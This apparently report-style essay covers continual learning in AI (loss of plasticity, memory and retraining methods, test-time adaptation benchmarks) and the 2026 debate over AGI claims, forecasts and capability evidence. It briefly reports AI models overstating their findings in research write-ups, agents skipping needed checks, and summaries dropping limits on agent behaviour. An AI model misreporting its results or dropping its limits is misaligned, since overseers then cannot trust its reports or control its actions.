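Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by giving image networks thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

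On early tasks the networks reached up to 88% accuracy, but by the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The same problem appeared in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant kept getting better at walking for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed. Many units inside the networks had become inactive or nearly identical, which left little variety for gradient descent to work with.

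The team's remedy is *continual backpropagation*, which is ordinary training with a small addition at each step:

1. Score how much each unit contributes, using a running average of |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).
2. Among units older than a set age, choose a tiny fraction with the lowest scores.
3. Give those units new random incoming weights, and set their outgoing weights to zero so that the network's answers hardly change.

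In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced a fraction of 0.00001 of the units per step, or about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. The network learned 100 image classes, adding five at a time. With ordinary training, its final accuracy was 5% below that of a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation closed this gap. The method addresses plasticity and not forgetting, because the network kept training on the old classes throughout.

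These results may not apply to language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much, and in one of their tests larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones. Weight decay alone also preserved plasticity over 5,000 of the two-object tasks, but the network that fell 5% short already used it, so weight decay wasn't always enough.

### What each way of keeping experience preserves

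Developers have four main ways to carry experience forward, and they can combine them.

| Route | What it retains | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Long context with summaries | A full record of recent work and a shorter one of older work | Space runs out, costs rise, and summaries omit things |
| Notes and retrieval | Facts and procedures in files that people can read and correct | The model saves the wrong thing, fails to find it or relies on an outdated note |
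| Periodic retraining | Whatever the new training data teach, for every user | Retraining is slow and expensive, and one user's experience counts for little |
| Weight updates during use | Facts and skills, without taking up context | Forgetting, loss of plasticity, and errors that are hard to find and delete |

Keeping the full history is a surprisingly strong method. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about one unfamiliar database. They measured learning as

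gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it made up 15 of the 60 points it was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its full history, and gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with ACE, a memory system that maintains a written playbook and cost more than three times as much to run. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieves the ten most relevant memories, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with its full history. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

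A full history eventually becomes too long or too expensive to use. In *RPMem* (2026), keeping the full history after 64 sessions took about 28,500 tokens per question, compared with about 440 for Mem0. Summaries save space but lose information. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), Zahn and Chana found that compaction lost 60% of facts and silently dropped limits on the agent's behaviour.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests notes and saved procedures on longer work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The models' weights were frozen, but their harnesses kept notes throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second try, and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures don't measure learning alone, because an agent fails an assignment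 if it misses a single checklist item, which may happen for reasons unrelated to memory.

Periodic retraining can avoid both problems with weight updates if the developer trains a new network on old and new data together. The drawbacks are delay and cost. Fine-tuning the existing model on records of what agents did is cheaper, but the model may memorise episodes instead of learning reusable rules. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied which records teach the rules. They fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion weights on recorded sequences of actions, such as moving blocks, then tested it on new situations without access to the records.

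More varied records greatly improved accuracy. With the same number of training steps, using records from 1,600 starting situations instead of 50 raised accuracy at choosing a valid action from 39.0% to 61.8%. Training only on sequences of 16 actions gave 64.4% accuracy at predicting the final state, averaged over several lengths, while training on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions gave 99.0% with 30% fewer tokens.

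Training on more kinds of action at once made each rule harder to learn. When the number of kinds rose from 5 to 20, accuracy at predicting the next state fell from 98.7% to 47.7% on the same questions about the original five. Part of this drop may be because a fixed amount of training was spread over more rules. Most of the evidence comes from one very small model, but it suggests that a log of one agent's routine work, with little variety, is poor material for teaching general rules.

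The most direct comparison between context and weight updates during use is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B streams of 21 to 44 related tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. The agent was scored on its first attempts at each task, before it had learned anything from that task, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

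| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Best use of past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on the weights | 51.6% |

Context therefore accounted for 20.6 of the 22.8 points gained. Reinforcement learning added only 2.2 points, but it raised the average under all four ways of managing the context. Agents with past attempts in context looked fewer things up, but they also often skipped checks that the current task needed. Reinforcement learning partly restored those checks, which may explain the gain. The method used 16 attempts per round and an automatic grader, which most users can't supply.

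Training can also update only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. *RPMem* stores each user's history in an adapter. Its scores stayed within 1.8 points of the original model's on tests of general knowledge, 1.4 on mathematics and 3.8 on following instructions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeated updates can turn passing feedback or a model's own errors into lasting behaviour. Training on one user's narrow data could also change answers on unrelated subjects, as training on insecure code and old bird names did.

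### Sutton and Javed's case for changing the weights

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks that a system whose weights never change is missing a central part of intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported his departure from John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and they set out their reasons in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

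1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other.
2. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation.
3. The most useful approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in, and developers can't prepare it for every part in advance.
4. The agent must therefore keep learning wherever it is.
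5. Learning of this kind includes forming new concepts, which language models do by changing their weights in training. A new context only changes how the existing weights respond.

Javed compares this with people who lose their internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn by watching their feet. He accepts that the coding company Cursor, which updates some models using data from many users, already does a kind of continual learning. But he objects that someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

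Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns during training. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In the two-task example, a tiny step size for the first weight would protect task A while the second weight learned task B. Continual backpropagation would supply new units. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply these algorithms to an existing one. Sutton and Javed hope to build such a model in the next couple of years, so the cure remains unproven at the scale of a language model.

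### Whether context, notes and retraining are enough

The first four steps of the argument are plausible, but they show only that a system has to keep learning, not that it has to learn in its weights. In the formula at the start of this section, s can grow too. A frozen model can write notes, save programs and correct both when the world changes. It can also learn new functions from examples in a prompt. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, this kind of learning accounted for most of the improvement.

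Retraining can then teach the model what notes handle badly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two months apart, so a developer doesn't have to wait years to give users a model with new training. *Cortex* describes a similar division of labour. Central training builds a shared foundation, and local learning adapts it to particular users and workplaces, though this local learning changes the model's weights rather than relying on notes.

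This reply is weakest at its fifth step. Notes work well for facts, conventions and procedures that a model can put into words and already has the skill to use. *Cortex* acknowledges that some experience can't be conveyed in usable text, and the feel of a worn motor in a robot's leg may be an example. Shared retraining won't supply that knowledge either if the experience is private or applies to only one robot.

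*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of the situations it covers. This seems to conflict with the strong results for context, probably because the tests differed. The paper's prompt methods condensed experience into instructions and then moved between unrelated subjects, while the other two studies could keep raw records of work in one environment. So context seems to be enough for learning the ways of one workplace over a few dozen tasks, but it is still unclear whether it is enough for years of varied work.

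### Measurements that would decide

A decisive test would give copies of one strong model the same stream of tasks and the same feedback, and score each copy on each task before it learns from that task. The copies would differ only in whether they used full context, notes, periodic retraining, weight updates or a combination, with equal spending on each. The stream would need thousands of tasks, far more than a context can hold. Sutton and Javed's fifth step would look wrong if notes and retraining continued to help as much as weight updates, but they would have a strong case if the gains from notes and retraining levelled off while weight updates kept helping.

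The test would also have to measure what each copy loses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests every task after every stage of learning and calculates

backward transfer = average of (final score on a task − score just after learning it)

If a model scores 80% and 70% on two tasks just after learning them, and 60% and 68% at the end, its backward transfer is −11 points, the average of the two changes. Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning prepared the model for later tasks. It is the average difference between the model's score on each task just before training on it and the original model's score on that task. The same study also tracks both facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and facts that stayed the same, because a model that never forgets may also fail to correct itself.

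Researchers could detect loss of plasticity by giving the experienced copy and a fresh one the same unfamiliar task and comparing how quickly they learn it. Some of these tasks should require skills that the original model lacks and that are hard to convey in written instructions. Javed suggests flying a drone that navigates by echolocation. If a frozen model with good notes could learn to do this about as well as a model that updates its weights, that would largely refute the claim that lasting skill requires changing weights.

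## The dispute over whether current systems are becoming general learners

In September 2026, two AI industry leaders said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI loosely means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the model's launch that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement included a definition or a test. Much of the dispute that followed is about what "general" means.

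### What "general" means to those who say it has arrived

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and considers it a detail whether it stores memories in its weights or in a written scratchpad. He says scratchpads have worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He also reports that some of the instructions OpenAI compiled to show its models how to do particular jobs now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods itself.

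Tests of learning on the job give the best reason to doubt him. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best agent kept notes throughout and still passed fewer than half of its assignments. That agent ran on Claude Opus 5, though, and Astra might do better.

OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Astra's published scores don't show that it meets this standard either. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

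Huang used a narrower definition when he said in March 2026 that AI had already reached AGI. He meant that an agent could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria says that even the billion-dollar company is hypothetical until someone builds one this way. A single hit product would also be poor evidence of general learning, because an agent could make one without being able to learn any other skill.

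Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of ability. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas language models need most of the internet. Both could be right about the same model, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth of skill and Bach about efficiency of learning.

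### Three reasons for withholding the label

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and it designs its tests to find the "residual gap", the things that people still learn more easily than AI does. Under this definition, a single ordinary skill that a system can't learn would show that it isn't AGI, but no test score can prove that it is. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop accordingly wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. The computer scientist Toby Walsh reasons similarly, and told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

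ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to expose the gap between humans and AI systems, but none of the organisation's three tests now shows a clear human advantage. Until it publishes a fourth, its case that a gap remains rests on what the tests leave out, such as open-ended goals.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on artificial general intelligence (AGI), concludes that there is no generally accepted test of AGI. It compares Astra's results with tests proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. These tests include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures whether AI can do paid human jobs. Astra has not been evaluated directly on some of the qualities these tests cover, and the society relies on evidence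 from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test.

However, the fact that a system hasn't taken a test isn't evidence that it would fail. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so some of the untried tests would probably add little information. This is less true of tests that need a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

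Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, wants success on varied tasks. He argues with two colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. His own standard comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. The tasks include:

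- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery
- translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check

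In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, a single system may be adjusted between tasks, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus will donate $2,000 if he loses, and Brundage will donate $20,000 if Marcus wins, so the terms favour Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%.

The bet is a better test of breadth than any single benchmark, but it sets the bar above human level. Its terms describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert and four as pushing the most proficient people to their limits, so an expert who managed only the first six would still fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. AI has also made progress on the hardest tasks. Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes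 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into computer-checkable form. To pass the bet's translation task, a system must do this for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Robots and continuous data

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of AMI Labs, dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that the true property of intelligence is the ability to solve "new problems you've not been trained to solve". In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.

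Yann LeCun's main premise is that current methods handle continuous data, such as video and sensor readings, poorly. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, but nobody can list every frame that might come next in a video. He told his audience that machines need a new approach to achieve human-like intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

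LeCun also asked on one of his slides why AI systems can't search for a solution to a new problem and solve it the first time they see it. Five months later, Astra did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is the strongest result against him. But the games use small grids rather than continuous data, so the result doesn't address his main point.

Evidence from robots trained on video comes closer to answering the question. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a 2025 system from Meta, where LeCun then worked. This world model predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a particular movement. The robot compares several movements and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The underlying model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of robot video. The system then controlled robot arms in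 two laboratories new to it, picking up and placing objects without training on that task.

This is real generalisation from continuous data, and it supports LeCun's preference for world models. But it is still far from clearing a table, which involves many objects, some fragile, and a long series of steps. Driverless taxis, a more mature example, show that AI can learn to drive, but with vastly more practice than a teenager gets. They are evidence against the claim that machines can't master physical skills, but not against the claim that machines learn less efficiently than people.

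### How earlier predictions turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The table draws on *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores past forecasts; *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which summarises a joint forecast; and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Chollet's forecast about ARC-AGI-3 comes from users who quoted him in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex.

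| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem | 2025 | False, but a later OpenAI model solved one in September 2026 |
| François Chollet: a leading model masters ARC-AGI-3 about a year after release | Early 2027 | Took about six months |
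| Anthropic: AI that exceeds the most capable people and works alone for weeks | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kapoor and others: existing benchmarks reach their ceiling | 2028 | Already true of all three ARC-AGI tests |
| Kapoor and others: AI still fails at routine real-world tasks | Through 2029 | True so far |

In late 2025, Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The claim fitted the evidence for a few months, since leading models failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Astra's results in September make the claim look badly timed but don't refute it. Astra combined OpenAI's largest training run with reinforcement learning and a harness that preserved its reasoning, and nobody outside the company can tell how much pretraining contributed.

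A broader reading of Chollet's view, that language models would need a fundamentally new approach, has fared worse. In the spring of 2026, Brockman told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over: "It is going to go to AGI". He may have been wrong about AGI, but systems built on language models did improve faster than Chollet expected, by Chollet's own account about twice as fast.

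Expert opinion from before these results is of little use now. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That month, Fortune (2025) contrasted such scepticism with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that AGI could come as early as 2026. The survey's respondents answered before models could solve any of the problems described below. The question also covered only scaling, while much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and better methods.

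Financial markets provide a more recent collective forecast. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra's release barely moved them. However, real rates reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and a system that learns very well could still spread slowly through companies.

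### Proofs, long tasks and a research problem

The best evidence that current systems go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model can't have memorised the proof, because none existed, but it may have learned every technique the proof needed from its training data. The result could therefore still be recombination, though the same could be said of most human proofs.

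Software provides evidence about longer work. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The method it introduced in 2025 fits a curve to the results of many tasks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long a skilled person takes, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours completes half of 27-hour tasks, 80% of those that take a person 6 hours 45 minutes, and 20% of those that take 108 hours. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

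In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure measures persistence in one field more than breadth.

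*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published a month earlier, gave a much less favourable result. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to about 43 and 40.4. Both models' write-ups also overstated their findings.

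Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their improvement doesn't show that they had become better at inventing such methods. Their failure to solve it fully suggests that the difficulty lay partly in making the method work, as well as in thinking of it.

Current systems show a similar mix of ability and unreliability in everyday work. GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. The site worked but had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

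In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) regard this as a general pattern, describing a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They consider AI general in the sense that a general-purpose technology is, because it has uses almost everywhere. They set no threshold for AGI, and their main premise is that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. METR reported that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which counts somewhat against a growing gap. The gap could still be growing if models are improving faster on tasks that are easy to score.

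### Checkability, training data or learning ability

Checkability isn't the whole explanation, because models don't do well on some tasks whose results are easy to score. Epoch AI's research problem is one example, since an experiment can show whether a training method improves a model's results. Robotics is another, since a camera can confirm that a table is clear, but clearing it is much harder for robots than writing a correct program is for language models.

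The availability of training data explains robotics better, because the internet holds a vast amount of text about mathematics and code but very few records of the forces and movements involved in handling plates. A lack of data could also explain why the models in Epoch AI's test did poorly, since companies often keep their best training methods secret. But data alone can't explain the new proofs, which by definition were not in any data set.

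Checkability and training data are also connected, because a model can produce its own training data wherever it can make and check many attempts quickly and at low cost. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds or minutes. An experiment that tests a training method may take hours and cost hundreds of dollars. A robot that takes five minutes to clear a table can make 288 attempts a day, so a single robot would need more than nine years to make a million. On this view, progress depends on the total time and money needed to make and check each attempt. This explanation fits the main results better than checkability or training data alone, and it implies that robots will improve quickly if simulations become accurate enough to practise in.

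It also leaves open how well models learn from little practice, the ability that LeCun, Bach and ARC Prize call general intelligence. A person can learn to drive in 20 hours, without a million attempts. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that a model can learn something new from little experience, but earlier practice on similar games could account for part of that performance. Epoch AI's problem is the best evidence of a limit, but it is only one problem, and the models that tried it without knowing the answer were not the strongest available by the end of 2026.

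Researchers could separate the explanations by choosing tasks that are easy to check but far from anything in the training data, and giving each model only as much practice as a person gets. Weak results would point to a limit in learning ability, because checking would no longer be an obstacle. If models did about as well as people, the remaining failures in robotics and research would look more like a shortage of practice. The Marcus–Brundage tasks can't settle this because they don't limit earlier training, and Marcus and Brundage deliberately left out physical work. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but that was before any of the 2026 results.
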